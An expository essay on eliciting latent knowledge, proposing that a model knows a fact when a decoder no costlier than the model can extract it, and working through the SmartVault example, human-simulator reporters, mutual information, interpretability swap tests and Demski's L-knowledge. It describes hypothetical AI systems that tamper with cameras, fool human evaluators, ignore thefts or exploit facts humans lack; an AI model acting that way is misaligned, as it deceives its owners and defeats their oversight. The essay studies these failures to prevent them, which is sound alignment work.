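# Defining what an AI model knows by what a decoder no costlier than the model can extract

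## What does it mean for a model to know something it does not report?

A network that learns one task, such as predicting video, can come to represent facts about the world that never appear in its output. Getting honest answers about those facts is called eliciting latent knowledge, and it is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, named the problem and gave its standard example, but left open what it means for a network to know something. One answer is that a model knows a fact when a decoder that uses no more compute than the model can read the fact from the model's computation.

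### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond from thieves. It has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is the predictor, the model whose knowledge is in question. It takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. The system searches over many action sequences, a second model imitates how humans would judge each forecast, and the vault executes the sequence whose forecast the second model rates highest.

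The search therefore favours footage that looks good, which some bad outcomes can also produce. A sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or let a robber take it while the camera still shows an undisturbed pedestal. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would work against a sufficiently sophisticated system. They also dislike the idea of people continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

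Yet the predictor correctly forecast footage of an undisturbed pedestal. Without the tampering, the camera would have shown the theft, so something in the predictor's computation must have taken the tampering into account, and in that sense it seems to "know" about it. This inference depends on the predictor being accurate over many different plans. A model that always forecast an undisturbed pedestal would also get this footage right, but nobody would say it knew anything about the camera. It becomes plausible that the predictor knows about the tampering if it would have forecast different footage for the same robbery without the tampering.

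To make a forecast, the predictor computes many intermediate values, including its activations, the numbers that the units of a neural network pass to one another. The execution trace is the full record of these values on one input. If the tampering affected the forecast, it also affected some of the values in the trace. A reporter is a program or network that reads the trace and answers questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. An honest "no" would let the owner reject the plan without anyone having to understand how the tampering worked.

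*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) resolves an ambiguity in the word "latent" by defining it as hidden from the person who asks. The AI may have a sensor that the person lacks, or it may draw better conclusions from data that both of them have. In one of the paper's examples, a drone streams its camera feed and laser range measurements to a human operator. The operator can't interpret the laser data, but the drone can use them to infer the size and distance of the objects around it. The SmartVault is also an example of the second kind, because the human evaluators can inspect the whole action sequence and still not follow it. They can't work out what the data imply, so the amount of computation needed to do so is a natural basis for a definition of knowledge.

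### Two reporters with the same answers

Humans can give correct answers only about situations they understand, so the obvious plan is to train the reporter on their answers about those situations. One could collect them by, for instance, letting a weak AI run the vault and tamper with the camera in ways that anyone would notice. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly in situations that humans do not understand.

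To explain why it might not, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables. A Bayes net is a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, so that one can compute the probabilities of the unobserved variables from the observed ones. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". Christiano and colleagues grant that real networks are messier, but they see no reason to expect a method that fails on such a simple predictor to succeed on a messy one.

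One reporter that fits the training data is the direct translator, which answers by converting the predictor's representation of the facts into human terms. Here it would search the points in space for the one that holds the diamond and set the human variable to match. In *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, the Alignment Research Center described the core difficulty as this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

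Another reporter that fits is the human simulator, which answers with what a human would believe after seeing the same observations. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor's trace, runs them through a model of human reasoning, and reports the conclusion.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer on every case that a human can label correctly, the first because the answer is true and the second because a human would give it. Their loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is therefore the same, so training on these cases does not favor either one. They differ only when the footage fools the human, in which case the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. The owner wanted a reporter for these cases, but nobody can label them correctly. Any errors in the labels make the problem worse,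 because the human simulator reproduces them and so achieves a lower loss than the direct translator.

Better labels move this boundary but do not remove it. Suppose that a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool a colleague who watches the footage, and then labels the case, knowing what happened. Of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software, the operator thinks of three and exploits one. The colleague thinks of three others, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates this colleague now gives a wrong answer, and training penalises it. But a reporter that simulates a more diligent human, who checks for all hundred weaknesses, gets the label right. It fails only later, when the AI uses an attack that relies on a physical property of transistors that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues also consider more ambitious schemes, in which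 AI assistants extend what the humans can understand, and each time they find that a reporter could still simulate the improved human.

Friedl and colleagues have since proved more generally that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. They draw the training environment as a causal diagram, in which the developers' feedback can depend only on what the developers observe. For example, an AI that answers questions about the weather might receive reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. If nobody measured the sunshine, feedback on an answer about sunshine cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone. An agent that gives whatever answer the evaluation will mark as correct can then do as well in training as an honest one. The theorem does not show how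 likely the dishonest outcome is, or rule out strategies that use something other than behaviour, such as the reporter's size, its run time or the parts of the trace that it reads.

### Why "knowingly" needs a definition

A human simulator that says the diamond is safe is withholding something only if the predictor knew otherwise. One might also require that an AI system never knowingly cause a catastrophe, and this broader safety standard likewise depends on what the system knows. The standard includes "knowingly" because nobody can guarantee that no harm will occur. A thief might steal the diamond by a method that neither the owner nor the predictor has ever conceived of. It is more reasonable to hope for a guarantee that a system will not go ahead when it foresees a disaster.

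*My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) gives an early statement of a worst-case aim limited in roughly this way. Christiano wanted training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He did not phrase the aim in terms of knowing, but knowledge is part of his stories. In one, a forerunner of the SmartVault, a model that predicts camera observations understands reality better than its human evaluators do. Some plans gain influence in ways that are obvious to the model but invisible to the humans, then use it to hack the cameras. If this were not obvious to the model either, the story would describe an accident rather than egregious misalignment.

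Christiano, replying to a reader who thought such misalignment perfectly natural, compared it to unzipping a malicious file and having the computer log one's keystrokes and send them to a remote server. Careful programmers should be able to prevent that failure whatever the facts about file compression turn out to be. He added that few failures differ clearly enough from what one wants that one can hope to avoid them in the worst case. The aim is thus feasible only because it is narrow, and if "knowingly" defines the narrow class of failures, much depends on how one applies the word to a network.

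Suppose a system counts as knowing whatever follows from its internal state. The vault's sensors pick up an encrypted message in which two thieves agree on a plan. Anyone with enough time could decipher the message, so the predictor counts as knowing the plan, even though it could not have deciphered a word in a thousand years. On this reading, a system breaks the standard whenever its data contained warning signs of a disaster, and no capable system could meet the standard.

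If a system knew only what it states, any system that states nothing would meet the standard. The predictor outputs footage and states nothing, so it would count as knowing nothing, and the vault would pass even as the robber walked off with the diamond.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) more recent plans partly avoid this difficulty. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. Because that target covers every kind of catastrophe, it does not require deciding what the model knew. An optional part of the plan, a tool for determining whether outputs look good "for the right reasons", raises a closely related question again.

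### Knowledge by use and knowledge by extraction

Philosophers have no agreed definition of knowledge to borrow. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) restates five definitions from the philosophical literature for language models and reports a survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. The two professions preferred different definitions. Researchers commonly test a language model by having it complete a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is", and say that it knows the fact if it answers "Berlin". Fierro and colleagues point out that the same model may answer "Hamburg" when the sentence is worded differently. The test also cannot be applied to the predictor, which does not complete sentences.

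Two of their five definitions resemble, respectively, the two broad approaches in the debate about latent knowledge, definition by use and definition by extraction. A pragmatic definition, which they take from the philosopher J. L. Austin, treats knowledge as a belief that helps its holder make correct and relevant predictions. Another treats knowledge as whatever a system holds in a "knowledge bank", a store from which one can extract it.

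On a definition by use, a model knows a fact if it behaves differently because of the fact and does better at its task as a result. Christiano and colleagues lean this way. In an appendix they list the features that would together strongly suggest that a model gave one answer while knowing that another was better. Several of these rule out a mere misunderstanding:

- The question concerns something definite in the real world.
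- The two answers are very different.
- The thing in question has observable effects, which humans roughly understand.
- The AI understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly wherever people could judge the matter for themselves.

The remaining features concern how the model uses the fact. The fact has to affect which output has the lowest loss. Something in the model's computation has to correlate robustly with the fact, and that correlation has to be a cause of the model's lower loss. Finally, on the particular input, the model's output has to fit the real world much better than it would fit a world in which the model's answer was right.

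This last condition is hard to apply. It holds for the question of whether anyone tampered with the camera, because in a world with the robbery but no tampering, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal and the forecast would have been badly wrong. But it fails for the question of whether the diamond is in the room. If the camera displays a fixed image, the footage is the same whether the robber takes the diamond or leaves without it, so the forecast fits both worlds equally well. One can recover the intuitive verdict that the model knows about the diamond by choosing a different comparison, say a world with neither robber nor tampering in which something else about the footage changes, but then the verdict depends on which comparison one chooses. Christiano and colleagues write only of "some kind of counterfactual". They do not claim that their conditions are necessary for knowledge,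 and they say that they do not know how to test them in an arbitrary situation.

They also acknowledge that they have no formal definition and do not expect one before someone has solved the problem. Until then, they rely on human judgment as the final test. They argue that they can do without a definition for now because every method so far fails in cases that nobody would dispute. They set aside murkier cases, such as when people who blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, ask an AI that models viruses about miasma. There may be no unambiguously right answer for the AI to hide. This defence is fair when the aim is to refute proposals, since one clear failure is enough, but it is much less useful for showing that a system meets the standard or measuring how far a network falls short of it.

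Under a definition by extraction, a model knows a fact if a reporter can read the fact from the model's execution trace. This should be easier to test, because a researcher can build a reporter and check whether it answers correctly without deciding which counterfactual world is relevant. The definition also covers facts that a model represents but does not benefit from, such as the diamond's location once the camera shows a fixed image. An owner would want to know those facts too.

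But a reporter with unlimited time could work out the theft for itself from the early footage and planned actions in the trace, even if the predictor had not represented the theft. Extraction is therefore evidence about the predictor only if the reporter's computation is limited. Christiano and colleagues already limit it for a practical reason, which is that a model that answers questions honestly should run in about the same time as the original.

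## Why not count everything that could be decoded from the model?

The most generous definition by extraction puts no limit on the reporter. Alignment theorist Abram Demski calls it Level 3, the most demanding of three versions of the problem that he considers. At this level, a pattern of activity in the predictor means whatever one can infer from it. Demski makes this precise with a probability distribution that covers both events in the world and every step of the predictor's computation. The translation of an execution trace is the probability, conditional on that trace, of each event that people can describe, such as the diamond being on its pedestal.

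One reason to use conditional probabilities is that a counterfactual test fails in simple cases. Suppose the predictor sees someone push the first domino in a row and knows that nothing will interfere. It then knows that the last domino will fall. To pass a counterfactual test, the predictor would have to stop expecting the fall if something had held the last domino up. It would still expect the fall, because its evidence concerns only the first domino, so the test wrongly implies that it doesn't know. A test based on conditional probabilities correctly counts this as knowledge, because the last domino nearly always falls when the predictor has this evidence.

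Counting everything that could be decoded from a model would include whatever follows from its evidence, even conclusions the model never computed. A model that has represented only how someone set up a row of dominoes would count as knowing how they fall, even if it never computed a single collision. If the row branches hundreds of times and the outcome depends on tiny differences in spacing, the decoder has to simulate the physics in detail. A correct answer is then evidence that the decoder can simulate dominoes, since the model supplied only their positions.

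Demski does not mind counting everything that could be decoded when the purpose is safety. The danger comes when the predictor knows something that humans don't, and a reporter that also tells the owner things the predictor never worked out does no harm. He objects that such a reporter would take too much computation to run. The excess matters more for judging whether a system caused harm knowingly, since on Level 3 the predictor would count as knowing the thieves' encrypted plan.

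We must also choose whose probability distribution to use. Demski considers using the human one, with perfect inference from human beliefs. It is hard to find a counterexample to this choice, because the predictor would have to know something even though no argument that humans accept showed that its state tracked the truth. But he calls the proposal a bit absurd, since it amounts to having people study the predictor and see what they can figure out.

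### The same information before and after training

One might hope to do better by measuring how much information a layer of the network holds about the diamond. The standard measure is Shannon's mutual information, written I(Y; X), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y, in bits, from seeing X. Let X be the predictor's input, h(X) the activations that a layer computes from it, and Y the fact in question. The data processing inequality is then

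I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

The proof takes one line. There are two ways to divide up the information that X and h(X) together carry about Y, depending on which of them one looks at first:

I(Y; X) + I(Y; h(X) | X) = I(Y; h(X)) + I(Y; X | h(X)).

The second term on the left is zero, because anyone who has X can compute h(X) and so learns nothing more from it. The last term on the right is the information that the layer has lost, which cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. If no two inputs produce the same activations, the layer is invertible and loses no information, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

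So no layer of the predictor contains more information about the diamond than the footage and the planned actions do. The execution trace as a whole contains exactly as much, since it includes the input. If the predictor computed that the robber would take the diamond, these quantities do not reflect this.

Actual language models also seem to lose no information about their prompts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, different prompts almost surely lead to different activations at the last position of the text. For any two prompts, the distance between their activations is such a smooth function of the network's weights that it is zero either for all weights or only on a set so small that random initial weights have zero probability of falling in it.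 Some weights make the distance positive, which rules out the first case, and gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not move the weights into the set. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, and rounding the numbers could in principle break it, but billions of tests on six models found no two prompts with the same activations.

The theorem holds at random initialisation as well as after training. An untrained network therefore holds exactly as much information about any property of its prompt as the trained one, so training adds no information by this measure.

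Information in a state can also be hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the vocabulary is a, b and c, the algorithm runs the model on each of the three, keeps the one that reproduces the first recorded activations, and tries all three again in the second position. This requires the activations at every position. The activations at the last position alone also determine the whole prompt, but recovering it from them efficiently is an open problem. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of the same inverse problem, also attributes the difficulty to computation, since only one answer is correct.

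A model can hold the information that determines an answer without having worked the answer out, and the computation still needed can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that a layer stores the product of two large primes. The product determines the primes, so the layer holds all the information about them, and on Level 3 the model knows both. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps with the method taught in school. But *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains that the fastest known way to recover the factors takes around 2 to the power n^(1/3) steps. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way, though most of the cryptography on the internet depends on there being none.

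Now suppose a second model stores the two primes themselves. Each model's state determines the other's, so the two states carry the same mutual information about everything. Yet only the second model could use the factors, say to break a code based on the product. Factoring is a one-to-one relabelling of states, and such a relabelling never changes mutual information, however much computation it takes. It can change measures of usable information, because they count only what a stated family of decoders can extract.

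### Rocks, walls and waterfalls

Philosophers of mind discussed a version of this problem long before anyone trained a reporter. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that we can interpret a rock or a wall as running any program. Aaronson restates the argument with a waterfall. The laws of physics take each initial state of the waterfall to a different final state. We can number some of the initial states from 1 to n, choose any rule that reorders those numbers, and label each final state with the number the rule assigns to its initial state. Under this labelling the waterfall carries out the rule, which could stand for factoring integers or playing chess. Searle concluded that intelligent behaviour in this sense has no bearing on psychology, because everything behaves intelligently under some description.

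The labels act as a decoder with no limit on its computation. To write the right number on a final state, someone must first apply the rule to the initial state, so anyone who reads a chess move off the waterfall must already have worked out the move.

Aaronson turns this into a reply by asking what it would take to use the waterfall to play chess. It would take a fast procedure for turning a chess position into an initial state of the waterfall, and another for turning the final state into a good move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that these procedures would solve the chess problem themselves. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that needs similar time and memory but no waterfall. If the conjecture is right, the waterfall contributes nothing to playing chess, regardless of who observes it.

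The conjecture depends on describing the waterfall's states in a reasonable notation, because a perverse one could include the solution to a chess problem in the description of each state. Aaronson accepts that his argument assumes a notation but replies that every computational problem does. For example, factoring would be trivial if numbers were always written as lists of their prime factors. There is less to dispute with a neural network, because it already stores its activations as numbers, in the form that its later layers use.

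Complexity theorists have also had to deal with empty translations. They wanted to identify the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They count a problem among the hardest if a procedure that is given answers to it can solve every other problem in the class. They usually allow only procedures weaker than polynomial-time ones, such as those with very little memory. If they allowed any polynomial-time procedure, every problem in the class would qualify, because the procedure could ignore the answers and solve the other problem directly.

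Aaronson concludes from this that a claimed equivalence between playing chess and simulating a waterfall is meaningful only if the translation takes too little computing power to solve either problem. This is stricter than the proposal that a decoder should use no more computing power than the model. Under that proposal, a decoder could ignore everything in the trace except the input and repeat the model's work from there.

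### Decoders that fit untrained networks

To show that a neural network implements a particular algorithm, researchers try to match each variable in the algorithm with some part of the network's activations. They test the match by running the network on one input, replacing the matched part with its value from a different input, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This seems a tougher test than reading out a value, because the matched part has to affect what the network does.

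Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the swap test is uninformative if variables can be matched to activations in any way. They let any invertible function rearrange a layer's activations before the swap. Under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some such function makes the network fit the algorithm perfectly. The result does not apply to most published work because that work considers only linear functions.

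They also found such functions in practice. When they reproduced earlier interpretability experiments with more powerful maps, over 80% of swaps in networks with random weights had the effect the algorithm predicted. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on a task in which the model must work out who receives something, as in "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the bag to". In language models with random weights, 100% of swaps had the predicted effect. The smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task, also fitted the algorithm.

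Aaronson's diagnosis applies well here. A network with random weights has not learned who gave the bag to whom, so the swaps succeeded because of the map. But Sutter and colleagues also found that as training went on, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, which has no parallel in the waterfall. Training had changed the network in a way that affected how complex the map needed to be, but not the score. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, though. Allowing only linear maps keeps the test from being trivial, but it may miss real knowledge, since there is growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

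The reply needs more adjustment when the network has done part of the work. The waterfall doesn't help with chess, but a predictor may have already worked out the robber's position, leaving only a short step to the conclusion that the pedestal is empty. A natural extension of Aaronson's test is to compare the least computation a reporter needs when it reads the trace with the least it needs when it gets only the input. If the trace greatly reduces the computation needed to answer the question, the predictor did much of the work. For example, a reporter that has to find two prime factors saves almost no computation if the trace stores only their product, but nearly all of it if the trace stores the primes themselves.

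In practice, we can compare only with the known method that needs the least computation, because proofs that no method needs less are extremely rare. No one has even proved that P ≠ NP, which would imply that some puzzles are much harder to solve than to check. A better factoring algorithm would not change a model that stores the product, but it would change how much credit the reporter gets for finding the factors.

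The comparison is also uninformative about easy facts. Whether the vault is dark is obvious from the pixels, so a reporter saves no work by reading the trace. The predictor may nevertheless represent the darkness and rely on it in every forecast. We can infer from the lack of any saving that the waterfall contributed nothing, but the same inference would be wrong here. This matters little to the vault's owner, since people can see that the vault is dark, but it means that the saving measures how much work the predictor did, which is not quite the same as what it knows.

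### Making the teacher's answers come out true

Limiting the decoder's resources is a weaker answer to an argument from mathematical logic. In logic, an interpretation assigns an object to each name in a language and a set of objects to each property. A sentence is true or false only relative to an interpretation. The human teacher's answers (such as "the diamond is on the pedestal") are sentences, and the values inside the predictor can serve as the objects. Training a reporter on those answers then amounts to searching for an interpretation that makes them true.

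The intended interpretation assigns "diamond" to the predictor's representation of the diamond. A scrambled one might assign it to the representation of some eggs, if the eggs happen to stand in the right relations to everything else in the training cases. The larger the predictor and the fewer the answers, the more scrambled interpretations will fit. Further answers can rule some out, but only if they don't follow logically from the earlier ones, since an interpretation that makes the earlier answers true also makes their logical consequences true.

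A reporter could also work out what the teacher would say and then construct an interpretation of the predictor's values that makes that answer true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in standard formal logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. A trace is finite, so the reporter needs an interpretation with finitely many objects. One exists because the teacher's answers about one vault are a short list of simple claims about named things, and a consistent list of such claims never needs more objects than it has names. This reporter would give the same answers as the human simulator. Even a guarantee of honest translation would not exclude it, because it never misstates what the predictor's values mean under its chosen interpretation.

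The argument idealises the predictor as a stock of neat, separate objects, and it does not establish how often training would find such a reporter. Limiting computation does count against a reporter that constructs a new interpretation for each question, because that reporter must both simulate the teacher and construct the interpretation. It does not count against a fixed scrambled dictionary, because looking up the wrong entry takes no more computation than looking up the right one. Structure does not always settle which entry is right either. For example, a model of the solar system with its labels removed could pass for a model of an atom. One suggestion is to train reporters on the work of people who analyse the insides of networks, and to follow each internal concept from when it first appears in training, so that its history helps to determine what it refers to.

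### Knowing every consequence

Epistemology has a version of Level 3. In the standard formal model of knowledge, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible world compatible with the agent's information. The agent therefore knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, because those consequences are also true in all of those worlds. Under this model, someone who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White can force a win. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* treats this problem, called logical omniscience, as a well-known defect of the model.

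A probability distribution has the same defect, because it must give probability one to every consequence of what it treats as certain. So conditioning on the position of the dominoes also settles how they fall. Demski hoped for a distribution that would be uncertain about exactly the consequences the predictor had not worked out, but he could not say how to specify the right amount of uncertainty.

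In an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, many people can quickly say whether 43 × 37 is 1591, but most cannot give the prime factors of 1591, although the correct answers have the same content. Whether they know this content seems to depend on which question they are asked. Aaronson suggests thinking of knowledge as an algorithm that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. People have a fast algorithm for checking products but no fast one for finding factors, so they can know one answer and not the other without contradiction.

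It is difficult to choose which family of questions to consider. The question of whether 432,150 is a product of smaller numbers belongs to a family that people find very hard, about large numbers in general, and to one that they find trivial, about large numbers ending in zero. Aaronson concludes that a person knows the answer if the question belongs to some family for which they have a fast algorithm and they recognise that it belongs to that family. He does not claim to have solved the problem of omniscience. The same choice arises for a reporter, which has to answer on many traces to be useful. A reporter might use little compute and be correct on every night when nobody touches the cameras. Whether the predictor "knows where the diamond is" then depends on whether the family includes the other nights.

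In 1994 Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed a formal solution called algorithmic knowledge. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes a model in which the agent has an algorithm that takes a statement and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent knows the statement if and only if the algorithm returns "Yes". The algorithm need not return "Yes" for every consequence of the statements it accepts, so the agent is no longer omniscient. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* points out that this definition allows an algorithm to return "Yes" at random, so the theory distinguishes sound algorithms, whose "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct. If the algorithm runs in polynomial time, the agent's knowledge is also feasible to compute.

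For an imagined agent, the theorist writes down the algorithm. A predictor outputs footage and comes with no algorithm for answering questions, so someone would have to find or build one, which again raises the worry that the builder supplied the knowledge. An earlier definition, from Moses in 1988, is closer to what the vault's owner needs. According to *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, it does not use an explicit algorithm for the agent. It requires only that some algorithm of a given class, such as those that run in polynomial time, could compute the knowledge, and a reporter is such an algorithm.

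But polynomial time is far too loose a limit for one network of a fixed size. It restricts only how fast the number of steps grows as problems get larger, so any fixed number of steps satisfies it. Aaronson estimates that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard takes something like 10^60 steps, which counts as polynomial because it is a constant. He argues that growth rates are usually a good guide to what is practical, but a reporter that took 10^60 steps to read one trace would be as useless to the owner as one with no limit. A definition for a particular predictor has to set a numerical limit on the reporter's steps or length, as Demski's L-knowledge does for the two combined.

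## How can "no costlier than the model" be stated precisely?

Christiano and colleagues set limits on cost in a formal problem statement, which they give in an appendix. They start from an "unaligned benchmark", a model trained on some task, such as predicting video, with no provision for answering questions. A solution supplies a modified model that does the same task and can then answer a question in natural language. The solution has to meet three limits:

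- Training the modified model takes a similar amount of computation to training the original.
- The modified model runs in similar time.
- When nobody asks it a question, its loss on the original task is similar.

A further condition, which they call the most important, is that the model must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. The three limits restrict the resources a solution may use, but they do not define "knows". A separate list of informal features describes knowledge, and one of these features is that the known fact helps the model lower its loss.

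Suppose the predictor relies on the robber's position to make its forecast, but represents the position in such a tangled way that translating it into human terms takes a hundred times the predictor's own run time. By the informal features, the predictor knows where the robber is, but no solution can report it within the limits. The proposal to define knowledge by the compute a decoder needs makes a limit on solutions part of the definition, so by that definition the predictor does not know the robber's position.

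The limits are also loose. The limit on run time applies to the whole modified model, the predictor and reporter together. The reporter therefore gets a tenth of the predictor's run time if "similar" means at most 10% longer, and as much time as the predictor if it means at most twice as long. The second reading is cost parity, the requirement that a reporter use no more of a stated resource than the predictor. None of the three limits directly restricts size, so a reporter could have many more parameters than the predictor if it used only a few of them on each question. The limit on training would restrict this indirectly.

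Any limit on the decoder has to grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even when the direct translator is arbitrarily complex, and Demski objected that this would make the problem intractable. Christiano replied that he meant complex in absolute terms, not relative to the predictor. A reporter might be only 0.1% as complex as the predictor and still become arbitrarily complex as predictors do.

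### Knowledge as a short, fast program

Demski's Level 2 makes a limit part of the definition of knowledge: people know something if a computationally close version of them could report it. Suppose a programmer owns a book that describes SuperSort, an imaginary method that sorts lists faster than any real one. When asked to speed up some sorting code, the programmer looks the method up and uses it, so in a practical sense the programmer knows how to write SuperSort. If the only copy of the book is encrypted, the programmer has to try something else, and does not know the method in this sense.

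Demski gives a provisional definition, which he calls L-knowledge. It concerns programs that read the predictor's execution trace and output two bits. The first bit indicates whether the program can settle the question on this trace. If it can, the second bit gives the answer. Let K be the length of the program and T the time it takes to run. A fact is L-known in a particular situation if there is a program whose first bit is "true" in that situation and for which

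K + log T < L.

The program must also be right in every other situation where its first bit is "true".

For example, a program that is 6 units long and runs for 8 units of time has a score of 6 + log₂ 8 = 6 + 3 = 9, so the fact is L-known for any L above 9. Doubling the running time or adding one unit of length would raise the score to 10. Finding this program shows only that the fact's difficulty is at most 9, because a shorter or faster program may exist.

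We can also bound a hard question's score by splitting the question into easier ones. For example, the positions of the diamond and the walls determine whether the diamond is in the vault. Suppose one program reads the diamond's position, another reads the position of the walls, and a third compares them, each with length 6 and time 8. Together they have length 18 and time 24, so the score for the whole question is at most 18 + log₂ 24, or about 22.6, plus a small amount for combining the programs.

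Adding the logarithm of the running time to the program's length gives a score that measures roughly how long it would take to find the program by blind trial, assuming one could recognise the right program when it came up. There are 2^K possible programs of length K bits. Running each of them for T steps takes 2^K × T steps, and the logarithm of that number is K + log T. The complexity theorist Leonid Levin introduced this sum in work on the best way to search for solutions to a problem.

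### Abstaining, memorising and being right every time

Without the first bit, a program would have to give the right answer in every situation. If all the sensors failed one night, no program could read the diamond's position from that night's trace, so the predictor would count as not knowing the position on any night.

Demski's definition would be much too lenient if it required a right answer only in the situation at hand. One very short program always answers "yes" and another always answers "no". For any yes-or-no fact, one of them is right, so the predictor would count as knowing every such fact at a very low L.

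The first bit allows a subtler version of the same trick, as Demski points out. A program can recognise a single situation, give a fixed answer there and abstain everywhere else. Suppose the footage includes a counter that numbers the nights from one to a million. A program could answer "yes" on night 731,204 and abstain on all the others. Storing the number takes 20 bits, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Another program could answer "no" on the same night, and one of the two would be right about any given yes-or-no fact about that night. So once L exceeds 20 by enough to cover reading the counter and comparing two numbers, the predictor counts as knowing everything about night 731,204. For real traces, the threshold depends on how hard it is to recognise the particular situation.

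Demski can accept this because, as he said at Level 3, extra answers do no harm. He needs only that whatever the predictor knows is also L-known. But a definition meant to establish what the predictor knows has to exclude the trick, since the stored answer came from whoever wrote the program. One remedy is to require the same program to answer on a large share of nights. Storing answers for half of the million nights would take about 500,000 bits if the answers followed no pattern.

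The converse that Demski needs is not obviously true either. L-knowledge requires the program to be right whenever it answers, so a program that is right 95% of the time does not qualify unless it can recognize and abstain from the cases it would get wrong. Yet if a program could read thefts from the trace correctly on 19 nights out of 20, the owner would surely conclude that the predictor knew something about thefts. Demski mentions but does not develop a relaxed definition that would require only a certain percentage of correct answers.

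He is also unsure whether L-knowledge covers the cases that matter most for safety. In one kind of case, which he calls malign negligence, a burglar fools the sensors and takes the diamond. The vault's AI understands what is happening but does nothing, because the theft does not affect its reward. People who blame the AI assume it could have taken the theft into account. L-knowledge offers a way to make "could have" precise, because if the theft is L-known, a close version of the system does take it into account.

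In the other kind, malign use, the AI carries out a harmful plan using facts that the humans lack. Demski imagines the vault using an undetectable exploit to launch itself and the diamond into space. The sensors show nothing wrong, but anyone who goes inside finds an empty building. He conjectures that if a system's plans depend on a fact, meaning it would have acted differently if the fact had been different, then the fact is L-known for some fairly low L. If he is right, a reporter that revealed everything L-known would protect the owner against malign use. He offers no proof, and if the conjecture is false, a system's plans could depend on a fact that no program within the limit could extract.

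### Why each resource needs its own limit

Demski does not say how large L should be. For a definition based on cost parity, the obvious choice is the predictor's own score. This choice puts almost no limit on run time, according to a rough calculation that does not come from Demski or the published replies to him.

Take a language model with 10 billion parameters of 16 bits each. Writing them down takes 10^10 × 16 = 1.6 × 10^11 bits. To process one token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or 2 × 10^10 operations in all. This is about 2^34, so the model's score on one token is approximately

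1.6 × 10^11 + 34.

Size contributes 160 billion to this total, and run time contributes 34. If L is set to the total, a reporter only a million bits long could run for 2^(159 billion) steps and still count as no costlier than the model. Aaronson's 10^60 steps for perfect play at chess would add only about 199 to its score.

With L this large, even the encrypted book counts as knowledge. If the cipher uses a 256-bit key, a short program can try all 2^256 keys and keep the one that produces readable text. If each attempt took about 2^20 (a million) steps, the run time would add 276 to the program's score. The thieves' encrypted message would count as known for the same reason. Demski introduced the limit to exclude such cases.

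Choosing a smaller L does not solve the problem, because any L that allows a program of realistic length also allows an absurd run time. To rule out a search of 2^128 steps by any program, however short, L can be no more than about 128. Every program then has to be shorter than 128 bits, or sixteen characters of plain text, which is too short for a useful reporter for a neural network.

Complexity theorists also use a measure that adds the time itself, instead of its logarithm, to the length. The model's total is then 1.6 × 10^11 + 2 × 10^10 = 1.8 × 10^11, so a very short reporter could run for up to nine times as long as the model. This limit is much more reasonable, but the number nine is arbitrary because it depends on the unit of length. If we measure length in bytes instead of bits, the model's total becomes 2 × 10^10 + 2 × 10^10 = 4 × 10^10, and the same reporter could run for only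 twice as long as the model. Steps and bits are different things, so any formula that adds them has to set a rate at which a reporter can exchange one for the other.

Separate limits need no such rate. If R is the reporter and P the predictor, cost parity in both resources requires that

K(R) ≤ K(P) and T(R) ≤ T(P).

Every reporter now gets 2^34 operations per token, whatever its length. The million-bit reporter therefore cannot try all the keys, and shortening a large reporter does not give it more time.

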